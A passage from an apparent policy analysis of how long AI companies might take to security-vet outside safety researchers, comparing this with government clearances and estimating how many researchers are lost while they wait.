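The waits in these calculations come from the government's clearance system, which handles hundreds of thousands of cases a year. AI companies would vet perhaps a few hundred researchers, and they could avoid the queue that accounts for much of the wait for a clearance. A company with enough staff might finish in a few weeks even if it checked as thoroughly as the government does. A company with one overworked security team and no deadline might take longer than the government.

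Because there are few AI safety researchers, each loss is more serious, as it is when the government recruits AI specialists. It would also take years to measure attrition rates from so few cases, unless companies pooled their records.

Companies have a conflict of interest that government vetters mostly lack. An agency vets people it wants to hire, so delay hurts the agency too. An AI company vets people who may publish unwelcome findings about it, so it could benefit from a slow check. Researchers could not easily tell whether a company was being cautious or stalling. An independent body could do the vetting for all the companies, which would also spare researchers from repeating the process for each one.

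Companies are also free to admit non-citizens, unless a government stops them. They could therefore avoid the largest loss in this estimate altogether.

The biggest difference is probably that outside researchers keep their jobs and salaries while they wait, as members of the proposed reserve corps would. The share who leave each month could therefore be closer to 1 percent than to 5. At that rate, about 95 percent of researchers would still be available after 148 days, but a project that loses half its value every seven weeks would have lost almost nine-tenths of it.
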